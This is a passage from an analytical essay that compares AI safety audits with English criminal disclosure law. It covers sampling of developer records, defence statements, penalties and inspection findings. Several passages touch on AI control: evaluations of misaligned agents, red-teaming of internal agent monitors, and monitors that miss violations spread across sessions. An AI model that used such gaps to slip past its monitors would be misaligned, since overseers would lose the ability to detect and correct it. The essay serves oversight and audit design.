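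METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which shows that an outside evaluator can examine the same risk at several companies. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found previously unknown weaknesses when OpenAI gave them deep access. All these companies cooperated voluntarily, and the reviews differed in subject as well as access, so they do not show how much the wider scope contributed to the findings.

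### Claims plus a random sample

One compromise would tie most requests to registered claims but also let the auditor inspect a random sample of everything else. The developer would know in advance how much extra material it would have to hand over, but not which items. The auditor would not need to justify the selection, because it would be random.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the developer has 10,000 items outside its claims, such as incident reports, test results and internal messages, and the auditor draws 300 at random. If N is the total number of items, K the number that matter and n the size of the sample, the chance of drawing at least one that matters is:

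P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is therefore the share of possible samples that contain nothing important. A simpler formula gives almost the same answer here:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^K

If 50 items matter, this is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. If only 5 matter, it is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%.

| Items that matter, out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
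|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | About 580 |
| 5 | 14% | About 4,500 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

A random sample is a reasonable way to find widespread problems. If staff routinely ignored alerts, many records would show it, and the auditor would probably see some of them. But a sample will usually miss a rare problem, and one message about a disabled safeguard may matter more than 50 minor faults. Finding nothing would also provide little reassurance, because even if 97 of the 10,000 items mattered, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

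These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every important item it reads. If it recognised them only half the time, its chance of finding at least one of the 50 would fall from 78% to about 53%. Drawing four independent samples of 300 in a year would raise the chance of including at least one of the 5 from 14% to about 46%, as long as those items stayed in the files.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how poorly random sampling can work at a larger scale. If each of the four incidents took up one transcript, a random sample of 300 from the 481 million transcripts would have had about a 1 in 400,000 chance of including any of them. Anthropic instead looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which narrowed the search to 9.2 million transcripts, and then used Claude to review those.

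An auditor could also use its judgment to improve the odds. Suppose it suspects that trouble is most likely at night, when few staff are watching, and 1,000 of the 10,000 items date from those hours. If all 5 important items are among them, drawing the whole sample of 300 from that group would raise the chance of including at least one from 14% to about 83%. If none are, the chance falls to zero. A sensible auditor would therefore divide the sample, drawing part from where it suspects trouble and the rest from everywhere else.

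The auditor would also need a complete list to sample from, which only the developer can supply. The set of transcripts Anthropic first searched was missing those containing its fourth incident, so no sample from that set could have included them. An auditor could look for gaps by comparing the list with independent records, such as logs of computer use.

Even a complete list contains only what the company has recorded. If the company has never tested the monitor on violations spread over several weeks, its files may contain no sign that the monitor misses them, and the auditor would have to plant such violations itself to find out.

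## The case against compelling a party to speak first, and the penalties that would be needed

A scheme of advance claims works only if developers make the claims, and if those that refuse, stay vague or state something false are penalised. English criminal law has faced the same problem with defendants who would rather not speak first, and has settled on a mild penalty that some critics still consider too harsh.

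### How a compelled statement can help to convict

The objection starts from the rule that prosecutors must prove guilt. In 1993 Michael Zander, a law professor who sat on the Royal Commission on Criminal Justice, dissented from its proposal for defence disclosure. Owusu-Bempah (2013), in *Defence Participation through Pre-Trial Disclosure*, quotes his view that "it is not the job of the defendant to be helpful" to the prosecution or to the system. Zander accepted exceptions only for alibis and expert evidence. The strictest version of the argument, which Owusu-Bempah thinks is not unreasonable, is that the state should not bring a case it cannot make without the accused's help, and that a prosecutor who fails to anticipate a defence deserves to lose.

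Sometimes an early statement directly helps the prosecution. In *Firth*, a 2011 assault case, the defence had written on a case management form that "Only contact was made in self defence". At a later hearing, the defence argued that there was no case to answer because nobody had identified the accused as the attacker. The court let the prosecution use the form, which showed that the accused had been in a physical encounter with the complainant. The man in the pub fight takes the same risk when he writes that he struck once, because he identifies himself as the person who struck the blow.

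The Court of Appeal limited this use of forms a year later in *Newell*. Judges should now normally keep such forms out of evidence, as long as the defence has followed the letter and spirit of the procedural rules. But that protection is for case management forms, and prosecutors can still cross-examine an accused on the defence statement itself. The law presumes that the accused authorised the statement, even if they didn't sign it.

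Early notice can also help the prosecution indirectly. Owusu-Bempah borrows an example in which a youth hits a plain-clothes police officer during a search. The youth plans to argue that the officer never showed the identification the law requires. If the officer learns of this before the trial, he can take care to mention in evidence that he did. Since 2010 the accused has also had to name defence witnesses in advance, and Zander feared that police officers who questioned them would influence what they said.

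Johnston (2020) also objects that defence lawyers have to choose between their client's interests and their duties to the court. The small empirical study in *The adversarial defence lawyer* suggests that people in the system now see the traditional combative defence lawyer as a relic, and that courts treat the defendant as an "informational resource". In *Efficiency without Adversaries*, Johnston (2026) argues that Fisher and Leveson continue this trend in their proposals, because they treat a contested trial as an expensive exception and expect the defence to help keep cases moving.

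Johnston also objects that nobody pays for the work. Lawyers told researchers that engaging properly with investigators before a charge can take 15 to 20 hours, which standard legal aid fees do not cover. This engagement is voluntary, and few suspects use it. Fisher found that lawyers claimed £53,000 for it in 2023/24, when the government had expected to spend about £5 million a year. Critics of compulsion can argue that suspects rightly see little to gain from speaking early, while supporters can reply that a voluntary scheme isn't enough. The figures fit both explanations, and the low fees may account for much of the gap.

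### The replies

The majority of the Royal Commission underrated what investigators can do with a few months' notice of a defence. They also overlooked the accused who would have said nothing at all after watching the prosecution's witnesses do badly. They thought early disclosure changed only the timing, because an accused who means to plead self-defence will have to say so at trial anyway, and saying it a few months earlier incriminates him no further.

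The legal scholar Mike Redmayne offered a better reply, which Owusu-Bempah discusses. He saw no good reason to protect surprise tactics, so he would let disclosure help prosecutors prepare for attacks on their case, but not help them build a case that needs an answer. He would therefore stop prosecutors from using what they learn from the defence as part of their main case. That rule would have changed the result in *Firth*. It would be harder to apply to the plain-clothes officer, because no one could show that he would have testified differently without the warning.

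It is also unclear how much surprise the defence statement prevents. According to Owusu-Bempah, prosecutors before 1996 anticipated the defence in the vast majority of cases, and defendants seldom ambushed them successfully.

The most practical reply is that the accused need not disclose much. As the Bar Council advises, a statement that puts the prosecution to proof is enough, so no one has to volunteer an account of events. The accused then gives up the chance to present an account at trial without notice. That seems fair to someone whose defence really is that the evidence is too weak, but harder on someone who has a true account and fears what the police will do with it.

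Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, which includes the presumption of innocence and a privilege against self-incrimination. In their 2012 review for the Judiciary of England and Wales, Gross and Treacy wrote that none of these rights entitles a defendant to ambush the prosecution. Owusu-Bempah would prefer a broader reading of the rights but expects that the defence statement would survive a challenge, because the European Court of Human Rights has allowed public interests to limit these rights. The objection is therefore mostly about what the law should be.

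### Section 11 and the case of Rochford

Section 11 of the 1996 Act penalises an accused who serves no defence statement, serves it late or sets out inconsistent defences in it. It also penalises an accused who runs a different defence at trial, relies on something he should have mentioned, or calls a witness without proper notice. The judge or another party may comment on the failure, and the jury may draw whatever inferences "appear proper" in deciding whether he is guilty. Some comments need the judge's permission, for instance where the accused left out a point of law.

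Suppose the man in the pub fight pleads self-defence in his statement and then tells the jury that he was at home. The prosecutor can ask him why his story changed, and the jury may conclude that he invented at least one version. But the jury cannot convict him on that inference alone. As the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row explains, the prosecution also cannot use it to rescue a case that is too weak to go to the jury, such as one in which the complainant's evidence has collapsed.

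An accused cannot avoid the penalty by blaming a lawyer. In *Essa* (2009), the defendant claimed that lawyers had advised against serving a defence statement, but the Court of Appeal held that the jury could still take its absence into account.

In *Regina v Rochford* (2010), the judge considered a defence statement inadequate and ordered the defendant to amend it. When the defendant did not, the judge sentenced him to 28 days in prison for contempt of court. The Court of Appeal held that the judge had no power to do so, because Parliament had chosen the penalty in section 11 and the courts could not add another.

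The Court of Appeal also pointed out that nobody could yet tell whether the statement was incomplete. A statement is incomplete if it omits something the accused later argues, and at a pre-trial hearing he has not yet argued anything. If he only makes the prosecution prove its case, a bare statement will turn out to have been complete.

The judges considered a client who tells his lawyer in confidence that he is guilty but refuses to plead guilty, and a client who will not give his lawyer any instructions. Neither has to disclose these facts in a defence statement, but each must state that he does not admit the offence, that he calls on the prosecution to prove it and that he advances no case of his own. *WLR Daily* (2010), a digest of new judgments, reports that section 6A does not require a defendant to reveal confidential discussions with a lawyer or to incriminate himself. This reading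 also protects the Act from an Article 6 challenge, because a duty to confess would be much harder to defend than a duty to give notice.

Judges seem to use section 11 sparingly. Owusu-Bempah found few reported cases on it but many on suspects who stay silent in police interviews. Owusu-Bempah suggests this is because judges dislike poor defence statements mostly for wasting time, and it makes little sense to tell a jury that wasting time is a sign of guilt. Gross and Treacy found no academic research on how such directions affect a jury's thinking, and the lawyers they met disagreed about whether the directions were useful.

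### The American condition

The US Supreme Court dealt with a narrower duty in *Williams v. Florida* (1970). Florida required a defendant planning an alibi defence to say where he would claim to have been and to name his alibi witnesses. The state then had to name its rebuttal witnesses. Williams, accused of robbery, named a woman who said he had been at her apartment. The prosecution questioned her before the trial, used her answers to challenge her testimony, and called a police officer who contradicted her.

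The Court upheld the rule, reasoning that Williams would have had to reveal the alibi at trial anyway and that the rule only made him do it sooner. He also remained free to abandon it. Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that a defendant who has to decide before the trial does not know how strong the prosecution's evidence will prove, and may give the state information he would otherwise have kept to himself.

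Three years later, in *Wardius v. Oregon*, the Court reversed a conviction because Oregon required defendants to give notice of an alibi but did not require prosecutors to reveal their rebuttal witnesses. Wardius had given no notice, so the trial judge excluded his alibi witness and stopped him from testifying about the alibi himself. The Court held that a state may not enforce such a duty unless prosecutors must disclose too. It left open whether exclusion would be a lawful penalty under a rule that bound both sides. In *Taylor v. Illinois* (1988), it allowed a judge to exclude a defence witness whom the lawyer had deliberately failed to disclose.

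England easily satisfies the condition in *Wardius* because the prosecution discloses first. A developer already has the evidence, so the equivalent would be notice of the auditor's criticisms and the material behind them, early enough for the developer to answer before publication. METR gives developers something close to this when it lets them check a draft for errors. The auditor would not have to reveal its planted violations before a test, since that would spoil the test.

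### Why English judges rejected heavier penalties

In 2012 the Lord Chief Justice asked Gross and Treacy whether the courts needed stronger penalties. They considered several and recommended none, for reasons that differed from one penalty to the next.

Excluding evidence would be the most effective way to punish an ambush, but the reviewers thought it the most dangerous, because a jury might convict an innocent person without hearing evidence that would have cleared him. Everyone they consulted, including prosecutors, opposed a general rule of exclusion. English judges could once exclude alibi evidence if the defence had not given notice of it. Parliament repealed that power in the 1996 Act, and the reviewers heard that no judge had ever used it.

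Costs orders punish the lawyers, so a judge must first establish that the lawyers were at fault. That is often impossible, because their communications with their client are confidential. Lawyers also contest almost every order, and the dispute can cost far more than the order is worth. Contempt would raise the same confidentiality problem. It would also deter few people, because many defendants have no money and someone facing a long sentence has little reason to fear a few extra weeks. Disciplinary action against lawyers risks punishing them for what their clients did.

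The judges accepted rare exceptions for deliberate manipulation. In *Musone*, a defendant planned to surprise his co-defendant with damaging evidence about the co-defendant's character, and the judge properly excluded it. In *Ensor*, the defence concealed an expert's report as a tactic and lost the right to use it. In *SVS Solicitors*, a law firm insisted that a witness travel from Australia, nobody then challenged the witness in court, and the firm had to pay for the journey. In each case, the court could identify who had broken a specific procedural rule.

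They also found that the prosecution is not always taken by surprise when the defence serves no statement. Levi Bellfield served none before his trial for murdering the schoolgirl Milly Dowler, but his lawyers had told the prosecution well in advance what they would ask in cross-examination, and had discussed it twice before the judge. Some people nevertheless blamed the missing statement for the distressing cross-examination of Milly's parents. An automatic penalty would have punished the failure to serve a statement even though it surprised neither the prosecution nor the judge.

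Fisher's proposal for late section 8 applications is equally cautious. A defendant whose application failed would get no further material, but the jury would still hear all the evidence he already had.

### Barring issues raised too late

Leveson's proposal to let judges stop parties from raising issues late without good cause would be harsher. His recommendation 88 asks the Lady Chief Justice to consider giving judges that power through a practice direction, an instruction on how courts should run cases.

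This comes close to the exclusion that Gross and Treacy rejected, since an accused who may not raise an issue may not call evidence on it. It also conflicts with current law as 25 Bedford Row describes it, under which judges cannot prevent an accused from calling an alibi witness whom his statement omitted, or from pursuing a relevant line of questioning that it did not mention. Defendants will surely also argue from *Rochford* that if the courts may not add imprisonment to the penalties in section 11, a practice direction may not add exclusion. The exception for good cause would protect many defendants, but not one who had a true defence and no excuse for withholding it.

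The Home Office wanted to confine the power to disclosure issues, and it also questioned making the first main hearing the deadline. Leveson had separately proposed a pilot in which that hearing would be held later, and Fisher's regime for the largest cases would have judges examine disclosure after it. A deadline at that hearing could shut out issues that the court had not yet had a chance to identify. The government will therefore wait for decisions on those proposals before inviting the Lady Chief Justice to choose between a practice direction and a change to the procedure rules. It has not said what safeguards would protect defendants who raise a legitimate new issue.

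### Which objections apply to a company

The objection from the burden of proof hardly applies to a developer asking others to trust its system, because nobody has accused the developer of a crime, and in a safety case the developer has to persuade others. American companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, and European law gives companies only a limited one. In *Orkem* (1989), the European Court of Justice held that the Commission could make a company hand over documents and state facts, even if they helped to prove an infringement, but could not make it admit the infringement. That rule would probably allow a duty to register test results, but it would not allow a duty to say whether the company had broken the law.

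Fear of liability is a more serious objection. A precise, dated claim gives a regulator or an injured customer something to prove false. If the company with the monitor claims to flag at least 95% of planted violations, one bad test could contradict it, but it is hard to say what result would contradict a claim that the monitoring is "robust". American courts often treat such general praise as puffery, which no reasonable investor would rely on, and reject lawsuits based on it. A rule that punished false claims without requiring precise ones would therefore reward vagueness.

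California reduces the fear by exempting statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption protects a company that tested its monitor properly and was unlucky. It should not protect a company that knew of the nine missed slow violations and left them out, so it works best alongside a duty to register contrary evidence.

Demanding a claim too soon also leads to vagueness. An accused was usually present at the events in question, or knows that he was not. But a developer may have to describe a system whose abilities nobody has measured, and early in training it may have no idea how well a monitor will work. If forced to give a figure, the developer could choose a very low one, or a high one that it would later feel bound to defend.

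Gross and Treacy sensibly suggested that a court should judge a defence statement by what it could reasonably expect of the accused given what the prosecution had served at the time, and that defendants should update their statements once the case became clearer. A registry could do the same by accepting "not yet tested" as an entry, requiring a firm claim before release, and judging each version by what the developer knew on its date. A correction should not count against the company merely because it is late. A company that finds a fault in its monitor a week before release must have more to gain from reporting it than from keeping quiet, and a rule that excluded late issues could easily reverse that incentive.

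### The penalties available for AI claims

When a client withholds evidence, financial auditors have long responded by limiting or withholding their opinion on the accounts rather than by imposing a fine. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, an auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence must consider how much the gap could affect the accounts. If the possible effect is material but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part. If the effect could be both material and pervasive, the auditor disclaims, giving no opinion.

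When the client's managers caused the gap, the standard also requires the auditor to ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the people who oversee them, usually the board, and looks for another way to get the evidence. If there is none and the gap could be pervasive, the auditor should resign where the law and the circumstances allow, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Under AS 3105, the American standard for public companies, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client imposes significant restrictions on the audit.

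An AI auditor could report in the same way. If the company refused to release its records of slow violations, the auditor might confirm the 95% figure "except for violations spread over more than one session, for which the company refused access". If it withheld the logs of the main test, the auditor would give no opinion. Readers would learn something true from either report, and no innocent party would suffer because evidence was excluded. The auditor also would not need to prove why the company refused. The need for such proof causes problems for costs orders against lawyers.

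The Securities and Exchange Commission generally will not accept accounts on which the auditor has disclaimed an opinion, so a listed company that refuses its auditor access may be unable to file its annual report properly. No comparable rule stops a developer from releasing a model after an auditor has declined to give an opinion. The developer might lose some customers, or it might find an auditor who asks for less.

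Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, and refusing the Commission access to the model for an evaluation. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. California's SB 53 allows the state's attorney general to seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including making a false statement that the law forbids, failing to provide a required document or failing to follow its own framework.

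For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum European penalty would be €300 million, or 3 per cent of turnover. A Californian penalty of $1 million would be 0.01 per cent of revenues of $10 billion, although a court's finding that the company had misled the public about catastrophic risk might hurt it more than the payment.

| Penalty | Who imposes it | What triggers it | Main weakness |
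|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified opinion or disclaimer | The auditor | Missing evidence, whatever the reason | Matters only if somebody relies on the opinion |
| Fine under the AI Act | The European Commission | Misleading or incomplete answers, refusal of access, other breaches | Requires an investigation and proof of fault |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | A court, at the request of California's attorney general | False statements, missing documents, breaches of the developer's own framework | Small for the largest companies |
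| Delayed release | A regulator, a customer or the developer's own board | A missing or unsupported claim | Also delays harmless models |

Delaying a release is the penalty developers would probably feel most. If a company expects a new model to earn $200 million a month, a six-week delay postpones about $300 million of revenue. The delay also keeps the system out of use while somebody examines it. The AI Act gives the Commission some power of this kind, by letting it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But a delay hurts an honest developer with a slow auditor just as much, and the money at stake would put the auditor under great pressure to finish.

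Delaying a model's release would also be a safer penalty than excluding evidence is in a criminal trial. If a decision-maker wrongly refuses to rely on a developer's late evidence, a safe model is usually released later than it should be, whereas the same mistake in the Crown Court could send an innocent person to prison.

### When silence gives the answer away

A penalty might be unnecessary if readers drew the right conclusion from a developer's silence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 how this could work for a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it. Economists call the result unravelling.

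Suppose every developer has tested its monitor on slow violations, and the results are equally likely to be strong, middling or weak. A reviewer who saw them would give the monitor 90, 60 or 30 points respectively. Developers want as many points as possible, and they can withhold a result but cannot fake one.

1. If nobody publishes, the reviewer gives every monitor the average, which is 60. A developer with a strong result would get 90 by publishing, so it publishes.
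2. The reviewer now knows that a silent developer has a middling or weak result, and gives it the average of those, 45. A developer with a middling result can get 60 by publishing, so it publishes as well.
3. Only developers with weak results are still silent. The reviewer gives them 30, which is what they would have got by publishing.

A reviewer can now learn as much from a developer's silence as from the test result. The same reasoning applies to vague claims. If a developer says only that its monitor catches "at least half" of slow violations, a sceptical reviewer assumes that it catches exactly half, because a developer with a better figure would have given it.

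The argument depends on several conditions that AI developers often fail to meet. One is that publishing a result does the developer no harm. Suppose that revealing the test would show attackers how to evade the monitor, and that the developer values this loss at 20 points. A strong result would still be worth publishing, for a net 70 points, but a middling one would bring only 40, less than the 45 for silence. Developers with middling and weak results would therefore both stay silent, and the reviewer could not tell them apart. Showing the result to an auditor in confidence would reduce the loss and might restart the unravelling.

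The reviewer must also know that the evidence exists. Suppose instead that publishing is free but half of all developers never ran the test, and that their monitors are on average worth 60 points. Strong and middling developers still publish. The silent group now contains all the developers without a test, who make up three-quarters of it, and those with weak results, who make up the rest. Its average is:

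(3/4 × 60) + (1/4 × 30) = 52.5

A developer with a weak result gets 52.5 points by staying silent, rather than the 30 it deserves, because it looks the same as companies that have nothing to publish.

Readers must also be sceptical enough to notice what is missing. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Players who knew a secret number could reveal it or keep quiet, and other players had to guess it. Those with low numbers often kept quiet, and the guessers tended to guess too high, which benefited the players who had kept quiet. Professional auditors ought to be more suspicious than these players were, but many people who read a developer's safety claims are not auditors.

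The same conditions explain why section 11 allows only a cautious inference. An accused may serve a late or empty statement because he is guilty, but also because he could not meet his lawyer in prison or distrusts the police. 25 Bedford Row advises lawyers to put innocent reasons for delay in writing before the deadline, which protects the client from adverse comment. This practice also leaves the jury with less doubt about defendants who gave no reason.

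A registry could make a developer's silence easier to interpret by asking every developer the same questions, such as whether it has tested its monitor on violations spread over several days. If a developer answered yes but withheld the result, readers would be likely to assume the result was bad. A developer that falsely answered no would risk a fine for a misleading statement, and it is easier to prove that a yes-or-no answer is misleading than to prove the same of a claim that a monitor is "robust".

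In English law, section 6D of the 1996 Act would require the accused to name any expert he instructs with a view to giving evidence, before he knows whether the expert's report will help him. Parliament had passed the section, but ministers had still not brought it into force in 2012, when Gross and Treacy recommended that they do so. A similar rule could require a developer to register each safety test when it commissions it, so that others would notice if it withheld an unwelcome result.

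Neither rule would require a developer to run a test. A developer that suspected its monitor was weak against slow violations could skip the test, truthfully answer that it had no results, and receive the 52.5 points. To remove that advantage, the reviewer would have to score an untested monitor as if it had failed, or let the auditor run the missing test.

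## Does a statement in advance narrow what is asked for?

Supporters of advance claims expect auditors to ask for less but more useful material once a developer has stated its claims. Critics expect requests to shrink mainly because auditors lose the right to ask. AI audits are too new to show who is right, but the Crown Court has worked under a comparable rule since April 1997, and civil courts in England and the United States have tried similar rules.

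### What inspectors found in Crown Court files

The most detailed figures come from HMCPSI's *Disclosure of unused material in the Crown Court* (2020). HMCPSI is the inspectorate for the Crown Prosecution Service, which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales. Its inspectors read the files of 555 everyday Crown Court cases in four batches between November 2018 and May 2019, usually at least two weeks before the trial date. They answered the same questions about every file, including whether the defence statement had arrived on time and was adequate.

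In the last batch, 37.6% of defence statements were on time and 90.3% were adequate. Over all four batches, the figures were 42.4% and 88.0%. These percentages cover only the statements that the defence served. It served none in almost a quarter of the 539 cases that required one, so about a third of the 539 had a statement on time and about two-thirds had an adequate one.

The defence made a section 8 application, asking a judge to order disclosure, in six of the 555 cases. HMCPSI thought this suggested that the defence was satisfied by the end of the process. The figure is not evidence that advance statements prevented speculative applications.

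The same Act covered every case, so the inspectors had no similar group of cases without defence statements for comparison. Applications were already rare twenty years earlier. *The Significance of Culture in Criminal Procedure Reform* (Quirk, 2006) cites a 2000 inspection that found them in about 2.5% of cases. Informal disclosure was more common, and judges often encouraged it.

Section 8 applications are also a poor measure of how much the defence asks for. Defence lawyers can write to the prosecutor instead, and HMCPSI notes that they commonly list the further material they want in the defence statement. Both defendants in *Regina v. H*, the heroin and timber case, put far-reaching requests into their statements. Defence statements can therefore include fishing requests, even though they can also prevent them. Judging whether the statements narrow what is asked for would require knowing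 how many items the defence requested and how many of its requests concerned a stated issue, but the inspectors reported neither.

Some applications may have come after the inspectors had read the file, especially where the statement was late. In the 131 cases without a statement, the law did not allow an application.

HMCPSI's follow-up inspection (December 2020) covered another 280 files.

| | 2018–19 (555 files) | 2020 (280 files) |
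|---|---|---|
| Defence statement served, where required | 75.7% | 89.6% |
| Served statements that were on time | 42.4% | 51.0% |
| Served statements that were adequate | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| Section 8 applications | 6 (1.1%) | 6 (2.1%) |

The rate of applications roughly doubled even though more statements were served, and served earlier, but six cases are too few to establish a trend. The samples also differed, because the second left out rape cases and had twice the proportion of defendants who had been held in custody. In one of the six later cases, the application made prosecutors review the unused material properly, so it would be wrong to count it as a failure to focus the request.

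### Better searches, but no less surplus

The two inspections contain better evidence about what happens after a statement arrives. The police must send the prosecutor a report identifying any unused material that meets the disclosure test. In 2018–19 that report was complete and accurate in 48.0% of cases at the first stage, and in 66.5% after the defence statement. In 2020 the figures were 36.2% and 68.6%.

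After the defence statement, prosecutors also did better at disclosing material the accused was entitled to, but no better at withholding material that failed the disclosure test. Calculated from the percentages in HMCPSI's follow-up, wrongly withholding material that met the test was the main error in about 23% of relevant cases at the first stage and 11% at the second. Disclosing material that failed the test was the main error in about 11% and 12% respectively. Prosecutors sometimes disclosed items they had earlier marked as not disclosable, without saying why.

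The defence statement may not account for all of the improvement at the second stage, because that stage is also a second look at the same files, with more time and often with forensic results or phone data that had been missing. The inspectors' figures can't separate the effect of learning the defence from the effect of checking again.

The issues in the statement may not have guided the search very closely. Prosecutors gave the police the required advice on what to look for in 60.0% of cases in the last batch of 2018–19, but in only 36.5% in 2020. In three-quarters of the 2020 cases that fell short, the prosecutor's office simply forwarded the statement by email or with a standard letter. Yet the police reports that followed were about as accurate as before, at 68.1% in the earlier batch and 68.6% in 2020. Officers may have seen for themselves what the statement implied, or much of the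 improvement may have come from checking the material a second time.

### Practitioners who did not trust the exchange

The government commissioned an independent evaluation of the 1996 Act soon after it took effect (Hansard, 2000). Joyce Plotnikoff and Richard Woolfson surveyed all the criminal justice agencies and studied 193 cases. According to Quirk, their main conclusion, published in 2001, was that the Act had not achieved its aims. More than 80% of barristers, defence solicitors and Crown prosecutors were dissatisfied with how it worked.

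Verkaik (2001), in *Fair trials at risk because of lack of trust in law*, reports that Plotnikoff and Woolfson described a "crisis of trust". Police officers and prosecutors did not trust judges to turn down inappropriate requests. Judges and lawyers did not believe in defence disclosure and did not trust the police to apply the disclosure test without prejudice. Plotnikoff and Woolfson thought judges' attitudes had been a major obstacle.

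Dissatisfaction with a rule doesn't show how much anyone asked for, since a lawyer might dislike the rule because it restricts requests. But the finding about trust helps explain why a statement might not narrow requests. Stating the issues doesn't change how lawyers and officers expect others to behave. A defence lawyer who expects a careless search still has reason to ask for the whole phone instead of one week's messages, and an officer who expects the judge to grant whatever the defence wants still has reason to record as little as possible.

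Quirk reached a similar view from 100 interviews with lawyers, police officers, magistrates and judges in one large metropolitan area in 1998 and 1999. She argues that Parliament wrongly treated prosecution and defence disclosure as equivalent and ignored how police officers and defence lawyers actually work. She also observes that prosecutors usually disclosed potentially relevant material when the defence already knew of it, which did not help defendants who were unaware of such material.

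A quarter of a century later, according to the Home Office's summary of his 2026 review, Leveson found that defence statements are frequently late or inadequate, which undermines both trial preparation and judges' management of cases. The inspectorate rated almost nine in ten statements adequate, but its inspectors could answer only yes or no, and a statement that meets the legal requirements may still give the prosecutor very little information. Prosecutors challenged only 12 of the 48 statements that inspectors considered inadequate in 2018–19, and 5 of 30 in 2020. Judges have few acceptable penalties for a late or empty statement, so enforcement depends heavily on those challenges.

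### Work that comes before the statement

Most of the work of criminal disclosure happens before the accused has said anything. In one fraud case, the schedule of unused material listed almost 11,000 items, and sign-off came after eight years. A defence statement would have come too late to shorten the schedule.

Despite all the work of listing material, many schedules are poor. *Making it fair* (2017), a joint report by the inspectorates of prosecutors (HMCPSI) and police (HMIC), examined 146 files, 90 chosen at random and 56 because the case had failed over disclosure. In the random group, 18.9% of the schedules of non-sensitive material fully complied with the rules and 22.2% were wholly inadequate. One schedule consisted of entries such as "crime report header" that didn't describe what the reports contained. In an attempted rape case, the police had made extensive forensic, video and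 witness inquiries but listed only the emergency call and the custody record.

Three years later, HMCPSI found that 79.7% of schedules were incomplete or inaccurate. Scottish Legal News' *Police and prosecutors disclosed evidence in less than 60 per cent* reports that, in a larger sample, the police fully met their disclosure duties in 734 of 1,290 cases.

A poor schedule prevents a focused request. The lawyer for the man in the pub fight could ask for one week of messages because the schedule listed the complainant's phone. If the police had left the phone off, or had written only "exhibit 14", the lawyer would have had to guess that they had it or ask for everything.

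The authorities also tried to reduce missed material by working from categories of material instead of the issues in each case. The presumption that prosecutors should disclose certain common records originated as a proposal in the Attorney General's Office's *Review of the efficiency and effectiveness of disclosure* (2018). In a police exercise on this material, the amount that officers revealed to prosecutors rose by 167%, and 60% to 80% of it did not meet the disclosure test.

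If officers had previously sent prosecutors 100 items, they would now be sending 267, of which between 53 and 107 would meet the test. The work of copying, redacting and reading the rest would be wasted. But in the 2020 inspection, police had correctly identified disclosable material at the time of charge in only 41.0% of the cases that had any. Whether the extra work was worthwhile depends on how many of the useful items would otherwise have stayed in police files, which is not known.

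### Liam Allan's request

Even a precise request fails if whoever holds the material searches it badly. Liam Allan, a 22-year-old student, went on trial in December 2017 on twelve charges of rape and sexual assault against one complainant. He said the sex was consensual. The police had downloaded the contents of the complainant's phone, and Allan's lawyers asked for the messages. The officer in charge told prosecutors that the download contained nothing relevant.

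Once the trial had begun, the prosecuting barrister obtained the download and passed it to the defence. It held tens of thousands of messages, including some in which the complainant continued to ask Allan for casual sex. The prosecution dropped the case after Allan had spent almost two years on bail.

Allan's lawyers had done what the rule on requests requires. Consent was the disputed issue, the phone was an identifiable item, and messages between the two people could obviously bear on consent. A joint review by the Metropolitan Police and the Crown Prosecution Service found no evidence that anyone had deliberately withheld the download. It attributed the failure to error, lack of challenge and lack of knowledge.

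The case was not unique. *CPS 'struggling to cope' in disclosing evidence to defendants*, a press report on the 2020 inspection, describes a series of rape trials that collapsed at the end of 2017 because police and prosecutors had not handed over crucial details. The Attorney General's Office found that investigators sometimes failed to recognise relevant material, and that prosecutors did not always ask the questions that would have exposed the mistake.

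HMCPSI and HMIC give an example in which the issue was even clearer. A man accused of robbery said from the outset, and again in his defence statement, that the supposed victim was a violent drug dealer who had robbed him. Neither the police nor prosecutors checked whether police intelligence supported him until a prosecuting lawyer reviewed the case just before trial. The intelligence did support him, and the prosecution offered no evidence, but by then he had been in custody for more than six months.

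In both cases the stated defence should have led directly to the material. Those who held it had little to lose by not finding it, and the accused could not check the search. An auditor who sends a developer a precise request and is told "nothing relevant" is in the same position as the accused, unless the developer explains how it searched or lets the auditor repeat the search.

### Agreed issues in the English commercial courts

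In the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial disputes in England and Wales, the parties agree on the issues before either side makes a wide search for documents. The scheme began as a pilot in January 2019 and became permanent in October 2022. Each side normally hands over its key documents with its written case. If either wants more, they draw up a list of "issues for disclosure", which are the main disputed issues that a judge will need to decide using documents from the time of the events.

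The parties then choose one of five approaches for each issue. Under the narrowest, neither side searches, and each discloses only the harmful documents it already knows about. Under the intermediate approaches, a party can request particular documents or narrow classes of document, or both sides can make a limited search. The widest approach is a search that includes documents which may merely lead to other useful ones, and judges order this only in exceptional cases.

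Suppose a customer sues a software supplier over a late delivery, and they disagree about whether the supplier warned the customer of the delay. They might list that as an issue and agree to search two managers' emails for the three months before the deadline. They could leave the invoice amount off the list, even if they dispute it, because they can settle it from the contract without a search.

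Unlike in the Crown Court, the party seeking documents helps to write the list, and a judge settles disagreements about it, so neither side can keep an awkward subject off the list by leaving it out of its own case. A party must also disclose any document it knows to be adverse on an issue in dispute, even if that issue is not on the list. It does not have to search for such documents, but it must disclose any that its managers remember.

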